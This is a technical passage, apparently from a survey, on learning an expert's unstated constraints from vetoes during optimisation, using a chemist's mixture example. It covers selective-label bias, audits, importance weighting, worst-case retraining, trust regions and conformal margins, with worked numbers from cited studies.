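Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied selective labels in lending. In one simulation, a new bank profited if at least 70 per cent of its borrowers repaid. It first lent to everyone above a cutoff credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820. It then fitted a model to those borrowers' repayments and lent to anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was above 70 per cent. When the initial cutoff was 650 or more, the bank's later decisions were essentially useless, however much data it had. Lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

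They also proved that repeated retraining may not fix a cutoff that starts too strict. Suppose each retraining has a probability of at most δ of admitting anyone the previous rule refused. After T retrainings, the rule is still wrong with probability at least 1 − Tδ. If δ is 1 per cent, the rule has at least an 80 per cent chance of still being wrong after 20 retrainings. This happens with algorithms that change their decisions only to correct errors on the training data, because there are no errors to correct if every accepted borrower repays.

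The result applies to the learner in the running example that only ever lowers its limits on temperature and concentration. It doesn't apply to every learner. The bank with a lenient cutoff, for example, did well because its model extrapolated correctly to people it had refused.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender who accepts every kind of applicant with positive probability can escape the trap and get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. Their proof uses a lender who accepts everyone the best rule would accept, plus a fraction 1/n of everyone else. As n grows, the cost of the extra loans shrinks to zero, but every kind of applicant still has some chance of being accepted and labelled. A fixed schedule, such as accepting every nth applicant, can also give this coverage without random decisions.

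Kilbertus and colleagues note that releasing defendants by a coin flip would be unethical. A laboratory avoids this problem because it can randomise which mixtures the chemist reviews without randomising which ones it runs.

An insurer that investigates only the claims most likely to be fraudulent is a closer match to an optimiser, which always takes the top candidate. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) compared this usual practice with selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of investigation proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, random selection appeared to learn the correct model, while the usual practice could fail to. They conjecture general conditions for success but don't prove them.

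Their analysis also shows that, under any selection rule, the model's average estimates settle as the data grow, but they may settle on the wrong values. A learned constraint that has stopped changing may therefore still be wrong, so stability alone is not a good reason to stop auditing.

### Questions at the learned boundary

The laboratory can also ask about candidates whose status is most uncertain. Rahat and Wood (2020), in *On Bayesian Search for the Feasible Space Under Computationally Expensive Constraints*, do this with an acquisition function that ignores the objective:

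a(x) = P(x) · (1 − P(x)) · H(x)

Here P(x) is the estimated probability that x is feasible, and H(x) measures the model's uncertainty about the constraint values at x. The product P(x) · (1 − P(x)) is 0.25 when P(x) is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99, so the search favours candidates near the learned boundary.

Because the formula leaves out the score, the questions can fall anywhere along the boundary, whereas the optimiser's proposals gather at the boundary's highest-scoring point. In the running example, the laboratory might ask about two mixtures at u = 0.65, one with v = 0.1 and the other with v = 0.9. The chemist would approve the dilute one and veto the concentrated one, which shows that the veto doesn't depend on temperature alone.

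Rahat and Wood compared several boundary rules with a Latin hypercube, a design that spreads its points evenly without using earlier results. They used five benchmark problems, allowed 11 evaluations per variable, and tested each final model on 10,000 random candidates. Their accuracy measure is zero for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect model. On four of the problems, the Latin hypercube scored about 98 per cent or more, which left little room for improvement. The fifth problem had seven variables, and only 0.5 per cent of its space was feasible. There the Latin hypercube scored 20 per cent, while five boundary rules scored 76 to 98 per cent.

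The even design did badly because 77 evenly spread points would on average include less than one feasible candidate. The best rule on this problem, also one of the simplest, picks the candidate whose predicted constraint value is closest to the limit, measured in units of the model's uncertainty.

A sixth rule, from *Active learning for feasible region discovery* (Knudde, Couckuyt and colleagues, 2019), scored only 35 per cent on the fifth problem and did worse than the even design on the other four. The comparison may be at fault, because the formula Rahat and Wood print subtracts the logarithm of P(x) · (1 − P(x)), which gives extra weight to candidates whose status is almost certain.

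A search that follows P(x) alone learns the boundary poorly because it chooses candidates the model already predicts to be feasible. Most of the answers confirm the prediction, and few are near the boundary. Knudde and colleagues compared their rule with "probability of feasibility", which samples the inside of the feasible region. Their rule gave more accurate models on three two-variable problems.

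The rival rule was stronger than its name suggests, because it multiplies P(x) by the variance of the model's prediction, which draws it towards unexplored areas (Nikova, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Trade-Offs in Bayesian Active Learning for Feasible Region Identification*). A search on P(x) alone would probably do worse still, since P(x) tends to be highest near candidates already known to be feasible.

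Nikova and colleagues also object that boundary rules produce too few feasible designs, which engineers want as starting points for later work. Their own rules generally learned the region at least as well as boundary rules did, and found more feasible designs. The extra feasible designs matter to a laboratory that wants to run some of its audited mixtures, but much less if it only wants verdicts.

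All these studies used numerical constraint values, so a chemist who answers only yes or no would have to answer more questions. Boundary questions also depend on where the model has placed the boundary. If the model is confident that a good solvent is forbidden, P(x) is close to zero for that solvent and the laboratory is unlikely to ask about it. A random draw from the refused region could still select it.

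### Follow-up questions after a veto

When the chemist vetoes a recipe with many parts, the veto doesn't show which part is at fault. Constraint acquisition, a field of computer science, deals with this by asking about the parts. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and Guns, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The system starts with a list of candidate rules and asks a person about examples. If the person approves an example, the system deletes every rule that the example breaks. If the person refuses it, the system asks about smaller and smaller parts of the example until it finds a minimal part that the person still refuses, then works out which rule applies to that part.

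*Solve Optimization Problems with Unknown Constraint Networks* (Belaid, Gotlieb and Lazaar, 2021) combines this procedure with an optimiser. Its method, *Learn&Optimize*, is for problems with a known objective and unknown constraints, and it can find the best solution without learning every constraint. If all the learned constraints are true, the best candidate under them is at least as good as the best candidate under the full set. So if the person accepts that candidate, it is the true optimum and the search can stop.

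The strongest case for learning from the optimiser's own proposals is that it focuses the questions on rules that could affect the best solution, which are the only rules that matter.

Belaid (2026), in *Optimizing Earth Observation Satellite Schedules under Unknown Operational Constraints*, applied the method to a satellite that photographs targets on the ground. Each target has a priority and a few time slots in which it is visible, and the goal is to maximise the total priority of the targets photographed. The hidden rules set a minimum number of slots between some pairs of images, because the satellite has to turn between them, and a maximum number of images in any stretch of consecutive slots. An oracle, such as a spacecraft simulator, returns only whether a schedule is allowed.

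In Belaid's small example, target A has priority 3, and B and C have priority 2 each. The hidden rules require at least 3 slots between A and B and allow at most one image in any 5 consecutive slots. The first proposal includes all three targets:

| Question | Answer | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A in slot 3, B in slot 4, C in slot 7 | no | the schedule breaks some rule |
| A in slot 2, B in slot 4 | no | A and B must be at least 3 slots apart |
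| A in slot 2, B in slot 5 | no | A and B must be at least 4 slots apart |
| A in slot 2, C in slot 7 | yes | stop |

The third inference is wrong. A and B were far enough apart, but slots 2 and 5 fall in the same 5-slot window, so the schedule broke the limit on the number of images. The learned rule is stricter than the true one, but this does no harm here because the limit on images already prevents the satellite from photographing both A and B. The final schedule has a total priority of 5, the best possible.

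Belaid then compared the method with two others on random problems with 10 to 50 targets, 20 of each size. One schedules targets by priority and drops the least important until the oracle accepts the schedule. The other, learn-first, submits 100 full schedules to the oracle before it optimises. The gap is the percentage by which a schedule falls short of the best one a solver found when given all the rules.

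| Targets | Gap, by priority | Gap, learn-first | Gap, *Learn&Optimize* | Full schedules in *Learn&Optimize* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.0% | 18.5% | 17.7% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 66.3% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| 30 | 68.0% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 14.2 |
| 40 | 73.4% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 16.3 |
| 50 | 72.7% | 20.3% | 17.9% | 21.3 |

For 40 and 50 targets, the solver ran out of time before proving that its schedule was the best, so the true gaps may be larger. Even so, Belaid shows that learning a few rules helps a lot. The method identified only 4 to 10 per cent of the hidden rules exactly. In the problems with 50 targets, it identified about 15 out of 368.

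The last column of the table leaves out the follow-up questions. With them, the average number of questions rises to 48 for 10 targets and 727 for 50, compared with 143 and 904 for the learn-first method. For 50 targets, *Learn&Optimize* needs 79 per cent fewer full schedules but only 20 per cent fewer questions overall, because each full schedule comes with about 33 follow-ups. A simulator can answer 727 questions in minutes, but a person taking a minute over each would need 12 hours.

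The remaining gaps also show that the learned rules were too strict. With 10 targets, an average run took 0.1 seconds and the solver had up to 20 seconds per search, so it had time to find the best schedule under the learned rules. If those rules had all been true, the first accepted schedule would have been optimal. It fell short by 17.7 per cent on average, so the rules must have excluded better schedules that the oracle would have allowed. The method never tests these exclusions because it stops at the first acceptance. It would take little effort to check them by dropping one learned rule at a time, searching again, and asking the oracle about any schedule that scores higher.

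The experiments also made the task much easier for the method. Its list of candidate rules covered only spacing and the number of images, which were all that the true rules concerned, and its candidate limits on the number of images were all close to the true one. A laboratory seldom has such a list for a chemist's unstated reasons. The oracle also never made a mistake, and one mistaken approval would permanently delete a true rule from the list. According to Tsouros and colleagues, existing methods that learn by asking questions all assume correct answers.

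### Asking for reasons

The chemist could shorten the process by explaining each veto. Tsouros and colleagues describe an early system, the Matchmaker agent, that required users to name a violated constraint whenever they said no. Later systems dropped this requirement so that less expert users could use them, and one also accepts arguments about why an example is good or bad.

A reason can still leave the rule unclear. In Belaid's example, a simulator reports that too much power was used in slots 10 to 25, which could mean a limit of 2 images in 15 slots or 3 images in 20. A true reason can even support the wrong rule. If the chemist vetoes u = 0.7 and v = 0.4 as "too hot", that makes "u at most 0.65" look right.

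Asking the chemist what change would make the mixture acceptable is more useful. The chemist could answer that the temperature would have to fall to 0.6 or the concentration to 0.3. These answers give two points on the true boundary, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). If the learner assumes a straight boundary, the two points determine the rule u + v = 1. Real answers would be less precise, and a chemist who works by intuition may find this question harder than a yes-or-no one.

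Robotics researchers get similar information from demonstrations. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), an algorithm chooses start and end points for a demonstrator, who takes an efficient path around obstacles unknown to the algorithm. It picks points that should make the path touch an obstacle where the model is most uncertain, and each contact shows where the boundary is. This located the obstacles more accurately than random start and end points did, in simulation and on a robot arm. The method assumes that the demonstrator's path is close to the best available and so goes right up to the obstacle. A chemist who leaves a safety margin in every answer would make the learned allowed region too small.

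### Letting the expert choose from a menu

The optimiser can also submit several candidates at once. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* describes a system that shows an expert a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every measure. The case study, a simulated cell culture with eight settings, uses four measures: the predicted concentration of the product, the uncertainty of that prediction, the probability of at least 80 per cent purity, and the expected performance if the settings drift slightly.

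The expert sets minimum values and picks a batch from the recipes that meet them. In the first round, the expert required at least a 60 per cent chance of sufficient purity and chose the five most uncertain recipes. After six rounds, the expert raised the minimum to 90 per cent and excluded recipes that would add little information. Only three remained, so the expert ran those instead of a batch of five. An automatic rule with a fixed threshold would not have made these changes.

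The researchers also simulated four kinds of expert, with five random starts each. The expert who always picked the recipe with the highest true value got the best results, but no real person could know that value. The expert who always picked the recipe with the highest predicted value came second. These results show that the choice from the menu matters, but they don't show how well real experts choose.

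The laboratory gets several labels from a menu in one sitting only if it asks for them. The system in the study trains its models only on measured results, so it doesn't use the recipes the expert passes over. Passing over a recipe isn't a veto, since the expert may have preferred another. The laboratory should ask the chemist to mark every recipe as acceptable or not, and then ask separately which one to run.

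A menu also omits options that the model wrongly undervalues. Suppose the optimiser in the running example builds a menu from the score, the uncertainty and the probability of approval, and the learned constraint still depends only on temperature. For any mixture with v below 1, the mixture with the same temperature and v = 1 has a higher score, the same estimated probability of approval, and a greater distance from past proposals. Every item on the menu would therefore have v = 1, and the chemist would veto all of them except the one at u = 0. The learner would quickly learn about concentration from these vetoes, but the best allowed mixture, u = 1 and v = 0, would not be on the menu.

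### Dividing the chemist's time

Suppose the chemist is willing to judge 40 mixtures and the laboratory makes every fourth question a random audit. The ten audits can be divided between the two regions in several ways:

| Audits of the accepted region | Audits of the refused region | Chance of missing every false acceptance | Chance of missing every false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
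| 5 | 5 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 7 | 31% | 26% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 15% |

The table counts only what the audits find. Most of the audits should go to the refused region, because the optimiser's next proposal will reveal a false acceptance anyway. A laboratory that plans to reuse the learned constraint with a different objective should put more audits in the accepted region, because the new objective may lead the optimiser to false acceptances that the old one did not.

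Audits are most useful early in the campaign, when a correction can still redirect many later proposals. If each experiment takes days, the chemist can answer audit questions while one is running, so audits need not slow the campaign down. They reduce the number of proposals only if the chemist's attention is scarcer than laboratory time, as it may be when software can test hundreds of designs an hour.

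The laboratory should mix the audits in with the proposals without marking them, since a chemist may judge a mixture less carefully if they know that nobody will run it. It should also record how it chose each candidate and with what probability, because it will need that information to correct for the skewed record later.

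## Correcting the learned constraint for a skewed record

Audits take the chemist's time, and a campaign may end before anyone requests them. The laboratory can still make better use of the verdicts it already has by weighting some more heavily than others, assuming the worst about the missing ones, or keeping the search close to mixtures the chemist has judged.

### Importance weighting

The error rate on the optimiser's proposals, R_q, can be far from the error rate on the candidates the laboratory cares about, R_p. For a finite list of candidates, multiplying and dividing by q(x) links the two:

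R_p(h) = Σ p(x) · 1{h(x) ≠ c(x)} = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1{h(x) ≠ c(x)}

The last sum is an average over the optimiser's proposals in which each mistake has weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The learner can therefore estimate R_p from the proposals by weighting each verdict by w(x), and fit the constraint by minimising the weighted error.

Suppose 95 of 100 proposals fall evenly within a region that covers 19 per cent of the square, and the other five fall evenly over the remaining 81 per cent. Each of the 95 gets a weight of 0.19/0.95 = 0.2, and each of the five gets 0.81/0.05 = 16.2. If the model misjudges one of the five and none of the 95, its plain error rate is 1 per cent and its weighted error rate is 16.2 per cent. The weighted estimate is right on average, but five verdicts carry 81 per cent of the weight.

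The effective sample size measures this loss of precision:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, nₑ is the number of labels. Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 1,316, so nₑ is 100²/1,316, which makes the hundred verdicts equivalent to about 7.6 equally weighted ones. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which the inverse of the selection probability is the correct weight but weighting adds variance. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer (2008) controls the variance for yes-or-no labels well enough to prove limits on how many labels the learner needs. That scheme suits candidates that arrive one at a time, with the learner deciding whether to request each label, whereas an optimiser picks from the whole space.

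### What the optimiser has to log

Weighting requires q(x), the probability with which the optimiser chose each proposal, so the optimiser must log it. If the optimiser always takes the top-scoring candidate, this probability is always 1 and weighting has no effect. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest two ways to randomise such a rule. The optimiser can turn its scores into probabilities, so that better candidates are more likely to be chosen but every candidate has a chance, or it can pick at random with a small probability and follow its usual rule otherwise.

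Suppose the laboratory has a list of 10,000 candidates and makes each question a random audit with probability 0.25. An audited mixture then gets a weight of about 4, and the optimiser's top choice gets a weight close to zero. Of 40 verdicts, about ten are audits, and these carry nearly all the weight, so the estimate of R_p is almost the same as if the laboratory had discarded the optimiser's proposals. Choosing proposals at random, with probabilities based on their scores, spreads them more widely, so more of them contribute to the estimate.

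An optimiser also rarely proposes the same candidate twice, so the probabilities change as the list of unjudged candidates shrinks. Farquhar and colleagues show that plain weighting is then biased. For the mth of M labels from a list of N candidates, they derive the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the logged probability. The weights all equal 1 if the choices were uniformly random, and for a few labels from a long list they are close to p/q.

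The correction fails for candidates the optimiser never proposes. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted estimate then falls short of the true error by exactly the error on those candidates. Suppose the optimiser has some chance of proposing every mixture that the rule "u at most 0.65" accepts, but never proposes one that the rule refuses. The weighted estimate averages 21.1 per cent, but the true error rate is 27.25 per cent because it also includes false rejections, which account for the 6.1-point difference.

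If nobody logged the probabilities, the laboratory can estimate the ratio p/q with a classifier. *Beyond the training set* (Damani, Brookes and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to compare new designs with training data. Here, the laboratory would mix its recorded proposals with an equal number of candidates drawn from p and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives x a probability ρ of coming from p, the estimated weight is ρ/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

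The classifier can't fill a gap in the record either. All four proposals in the running example have v = 0.4 exactly, which a random mixture almost never has, so a good classifier would separate the two groups perfectly and leave no usable weights. The same problem arises for returned proposals on the learned boundary, since *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* proves that no such ratio exists there.

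### When weights change the fit

Both "u at most 0.65" and "u + v at most 1.05" fit all four verdicts in the running example, so both have zero error whatever the weights are, and weighting cannot favour the better rule. Weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit every verdict, because they then determine which verdicts it gets wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved a straight line fitted to curved data but slightly worsened most of the neural networks they trained to classify images. They attribute the worsening to two biases that had partly cancelled out. A flexible model fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too low, and active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes that error look too high. Weighting removes only the second bias.

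The two errors may not cancel in a veto loop. In the running example, testing "u at most 0.65" only at v = 0.4 also made its error look too low. Farquhar and colleagues more confidently recommend weighting for testing a finished model, where overfitting no longer matters. A laboratory could follow this advice by weighting the verdicts it held back from training.

### Autofocusing

The weights so far have aimed at a fixed distribution p, but the laboratory may care most about accuracy wherever the search is heading. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, propose retraining the model for that region as the search moves, which they call autofocusing. They assume that the laboratory has a fixed set of measurements and can't get more. The search is a probability distribution over designs, and each round has three steps:

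1. Draw designs from the search distribution and use the predictive model to score them.
2. Refit the search distribution to these designs, giving more weight to those with high scores.
3. Retrain the predictive model on the original measurements, weighting each by the density of the search distribution at that design divided by the density of the original data.

As the search moves away from the data, the effective sample size shrinks. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest monitoring it and skipping the retraining when it gets too small. They also suggest raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, and used 0.2 in their main experiment. In the example of 100 proposals, that power changes the weights from 0.2 and 16.2 to 0.72 and 1.75. This reduces the variance, raising the effective sample size from 7.6 to about 92, but it also removes most of the correction, because a rare verdict now counts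 only 2.4 times as much as a common one instead of 81 times.

The main experiment was a search for superconductors with a high critical temperature, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. Fannjiang and Listgarten fitted a model to 21,263 known materials and treated its predictions as the truth. They simulated training data resembling the 80 per cent of materials with the lowest critical temperatures, then ran six search methods ten times each, with and without autofocusing. The table gives the median critical temperature of the designs that the predictive model rated highest, and that model's error on those designs, both in kelvin.

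| Search method | Median, fixed model | Median, autofocused | Error, fixed model | Error, autofocused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback | 49.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 148.3 | 29.4 |
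| Covariance matrix adaptation | 42.1 | 50.2 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

Autofocusing led to better designs with all six methods, but the model's error rose with reward-weighted regression. That search probably stayed near the data until autofocusing drew it further out. For a learned constraint, the errors matter more than the medians, because violations come from errors at the returned proposal.

In a simpler test with one variable, autofocusing helped most when the data were moderately informative. It made little difference when the data contained almost no information about the best design or already included it.

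A later review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, lists autofocusing among several ways to make such models more robust, but doesn't test it. Another method it describes trains the model to underestimate the value of designs far from the data. Damani and colleagues didn't test autofocusing either, but their laboratory experiments measured the problem it addresses. They optimised the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy and tested designs from every stage of the search. The model was accurate on held-out data, but its error rose sharply as the search went on, and most late designs failed basic requirements for a working protein.

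Fannjiang and Listgarten correct a model of the objective, whereas in the running example the objective is known and the constraint is uncertain. The third step carries over easily, because a learner can weight the loss on a verdict as it weights the loss on a measurement. But in a veto loop the chemist can judge the next proposal, which is usually more informative than reweighting old verdicts. Autofocusing is therefore most useful to a laboratory that has stopped asking the chemist. It also needs data from the region the search is moving towards. In the running example the search moves towards v = 1, and none of the four verdicts is near that value.

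### Worst-case retraining

Valdrighi and colleagues keep refused loan applicants in the training data and assume the worst about their missing labels. In a veto loop, the corresponding cases are the mixtures the optimiser never proposed, so the laboratory would add a random sample of those to its training data.

Suppose the chance that applicant x would repay is unknown but lies between l and u. Let ℓ₀ be the model's penalty if x would default, ℓ₁ its penalty if x would repay, and Δ = ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. The expected penalty is at most the larger of ℓ₀ + lΔ and ℓ₀ + uΔ. For training, Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth version,

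ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

which is never more than 0.69 above that maximum. Accepted applicants keep the ordinary penalty.

In their small lending example, where everyone would repay, retraining on accepted applicants pushed the parameter θ from near its correct value of 0 to its maximum, say 5. If the lender knows nothing about the refused applicants, l is 0 and u is 1, and the average worst-case penalty is

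log(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.9 log(1 + e^θ)

This is lowest at θ = log(10/9), or about 0.105, which is much closer to the right answer. But the lender still wrongly refuses the same 90 per cent of applicants, because their score of −0.105 is below zero. The model is less overconfident, since it now gives them a 47 per cent chance of repaying instead of 0.7 per cent. If the lender also knew that at least half of them would repay, the method would return θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone.

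The method therefore depends on good limits. Valdrighi and colleagues derive them by assuming that the chance of repayment changes by at most L per unit of distance between applicants. If an accepted applicant has a chance α of repaying, an applicant at distance d from them has a chance between α − Ld and α + Ld.

This assumption suits gradual changes in credit risk better than a chemist's sharp limit. In the running example, the verdict changes from approval at u = 0.6 to a veto at u = 0.7, so L must be at least 10. With L at 10, the record provides no information about mixtures more than 0.1 from each of the four proposals. But no finite L is correct, because the chemist's verdict changes abruptly at the true boundary.

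Valdrighi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one round of worst-case retraining can land from the model trained on every label. For logistic regression the distance is at most

(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

where R is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector, γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the training penalty, and O is 1 for labelled cases and 0 for the rest. The guarantee tightens as more cases get labels or the limits narrow. It can also be very loose. In the small example γ is about 0.00665 and the formula gives 135, although θ can move by only 5 and the actual distance is 0.105. Over many rounds the guarantee also depends on how strongly applicants respond to the lender's model, but a chemist with a fixed rule doesn't respond at all.

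The method was tested in a simulation based on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Worst-case retraining came closer than the other methods to matching a lender who saw every label. One of the others, which combines weighting with a predictive model, diverged, possibly because a fixed acceptance threshold violates its assumptions. The limits for refused applicants narrowed to averages of about 0.16 and 0.24. Most of these applicants would have defaulted, so the simulation did not test the harder case in which the lender refuses mostly applicants who would have repaid.

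The researchers gave the method the correct L. Making L 50 per cent too large or too small left the loss unchanged to three decimal places, but the guarantee no longer holds if L is too small. They note that a lender with a fixed threshold can't work out L from accepted applicants alone. In a separate test they estimated L from a few applicants accepted at random, so in practice this correction may need audits as well.

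### Keeping the search near the record

The laboratory can leave the model unchanged and stop the optimiser from searching where the model has little data. Researchers call the permitted region a trust region or a validity domain. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) compares several. The simplest is the smallest box that contains all the recorded points. A tighter one is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the points.

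The four proposals in the running example lie on one line, so their hull is the segment from u = 0.5 to u = 0.8 at v = 0.4. Under "u at most 0.65", the best mixture on this segment is u = 0.65 and v = 0.4. That mixture is still forbidden, but its u + v of 1.05 is much less extreme than the 1.65 that the optimiser reached without the hull.

A hull around only the two approved proposals is safe, because any mixture between two allowed ones is also allowed under the chemist's rule. But the best mixture it contains is u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, which the chemist has already approved, so the search can't improve on 0.8. If the hull were extended by 0.05 in every direction, it would still cover only 1.8 per cent of the square, and its best mixture would be forbidden.

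An approved audit at u = 0.8 and v = 0.1 would turn the hull into a small triangle and raise the best available score to 0.85. The hull is safe only if the allowed region has no gaps or dents. If two good recipes have only forbidden recipes between them, the hull includes those forbidden recipes too.

Zhu and Burer propose an extended hull that uses the measured results as well as the inputs. Their example minimises (x − 1.75)², measured at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. A straight line fitted to the four results has its minimum within the ordinary hull at x = 1, where it predicts 0.09 but the true value is 0.56. The extended hull is the quadrilateral around the four measured points on the graph. Requiring the predicted point to lie inside it moves the answer to about x = 1.37, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value is 0.14.

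Most of their 37,800 experiments involved a learned objective, but two further problems had a learned constraint. In one, a point in five dimensions had to stay within a sphere, and in the other, a company had to set two prices without creating more demand than it could meet. The table gives median errors relative to those with the box.

| Permitted region | Sphere: violation | Sphere: error in best score | Prices: violation | Prices: error in best score |
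|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Convex hull | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Extended hull | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 10.81 |
| Extended hull, widened by 5% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ordinary hull hardly reduced violations in either problem. The samples surrounded the true limit, so the hull probably included most of the places where the model was wrong. But on a ten-dimensional version of the sphere, it cut the median violation by 81 per cent. The extended hull nearly eliminated violations but gave a much worse estimate of the best score. Widening it by 5 per cent worked well for the sphere but removed the whole benefit for the prices, so a laboratory can't assume one setting will suit every problem.

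A hull can also use a lot of resources. In the tests by Thind and colleagues, even the hull setting that used the least exceeded the largest budget they allowed the other methods.

Zhu and Burer also applied the regions to avocado prices in eight parts of the United States. With only a $2 cap, the optimiser set seven prices at the cap and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. The prediction fell to $39.5 million with the box, $38.0 million with the hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. Average revenue in comparable weeks had been $31.1 million. Nobody tried the prices, so the predictions may have fallen because they became more realistic, because the regions excluded more profitable prices, or both.

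These results all come from numerical measurements, and Zhu and Burer leave yes-or-no models for future work. In the running example, extending the hull of approved proposals would add nothing, because every approval has the same value and the score is linear in the two settings.

The classifier of Damani and colleagues can define a more flexible region that follows the shape of the record, including any gaps. However, the laboratory has to choose a cutoff on ρ to exclude designs that the classifier can too easily tell apart from the training data.

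### What each correction assumes

| Correction | Assumption | Error it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The optimiser had a known, non-zero chance of proposing every kind of candidate that matters | Mistakes where it never proposes, and a wrong rule that fits every verdict |
| Autofocusing | The record has enough labels where the search is heading | Mistakes beyond the record |
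| Worst-case retraining | The limits on the missing labels are correct | Wrong decisions where those limits are wide |
| Hull of approved proposals | Everything between allowed candidates is also allowed | False rejections outside the hull |

All four corrections also rely on the chemist's verdicts being right, and some make a wrong verdict more damaging. In the example of 100 proposals, a mistaken approval in the rarely searched region counts 81 times as much as one in the region the optimiser favours. With a hull, one mistaken approval far from the other approvals admits every mixture between it and them.

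## Setting a margin and testing it on returned proposals

If the learned constraint still has errors after every correction, the laboratory can keep proposals a margin m inside the learned boundary. In the reaction whose only setting is temperature, if the true limit is T and the learned limit is T + e, the optimiser then proposes T + e − m, which is forbidden only if the error e is larger than m.

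### How large the margin must be

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With one solvent, the proposal is allowed with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. A violation rate of 5 per cent requires Φ(m/σ) = 0.95, so m is 1.64σ.

With K equally good solvents and independent errors, the optimiser picks the solvent with the highest learned limit. Its proposal is allowed only if none of the K errors exceeds m, so the laboratory needs

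Φ(m/σ)^K = 0.95, which gives m = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/K))

The table applies this to errors of 5 degrees. The last column gives the violation rate if the laboratory uses 1.64σ anyway.

| K | Margin needed | In degrees | Violations with 1.64σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64σ | 8.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.32σ | 11.6 | 22.6% |
| 100 | 3.28σ | 16.4 | 99.4% |

A laboratory that checks its limits on randomly chosen solvents will arrive at a margin of 1.64σ. This is right for a random solvent, however many solvents there are, but too small for the one the optimiser selects.

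With normal errors, going from 1 direction to 100 only doubles the margin. The margin has to grow much more if the errors have heavier tails. With Cauchy errors, it goes from about 6 times the median error to about 620 times. A laboratory rarely knows the shape of the tails and can't count its K, so instead of calculating the margin, it has to try one and see how often the returned proposals violate the true constraint.

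A margin also works only in the direction the laboratory applies it. Under "u at most 0.65", the optimiser always chooses v = 1, so the temperature limit would have to drop by 0.65, to 0, before the returned mixture was allowed. Under "u + v at most 1.05", a margin of 0.05 is enough.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets a margin from data, without assuming normal errors or a correct model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. For a constraint with a measurable value, it goes like this:

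1. Fit the model, then leave it alone.
2. Take n new candidates at random and measure how far the true constraint value exceeds the model's prediction for each.
3. Sort these errors and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. Add that error, as a margin, to every later prediction.

With 99 candidates and an α of 10 per cent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the laboratory draws one more random candidate, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however good the model is, although a bad model leads to a large margin.

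The conformal margin requires the new candidate to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A returned proposal isn't exchangeable, because the optimiser tends to select points where the model is too lenient. This is why the conformal margin hardly reduced violations in the engineering tests.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) presents C-MICL, a method that builds a conformal margin into the optimisation problem, and proves that the solution is feasible with probability at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the margin covers forbidden candidates equally often whether or not the padded constraint accepts them. But a forbidden candidate can pass the padded constraint only if the margin failed to cover it, so coverage among accepted forbidden candidates is zero, and the assumption fails whenever the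 optimiser could return one.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no labels. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a drone's flights and stop any that become unsafe. They then mark out a region around the states where flights were stopped, sized so that it should contain, for example, 90 per cent of future failures. In a simulation, where collisions replaced the person's stops, the original flight planner crashed in 52 per cent of runs. When they forbade the planner to enter the region, it still crashed in 32 per cent, mostly at obstacle corners that the region didn't cover.

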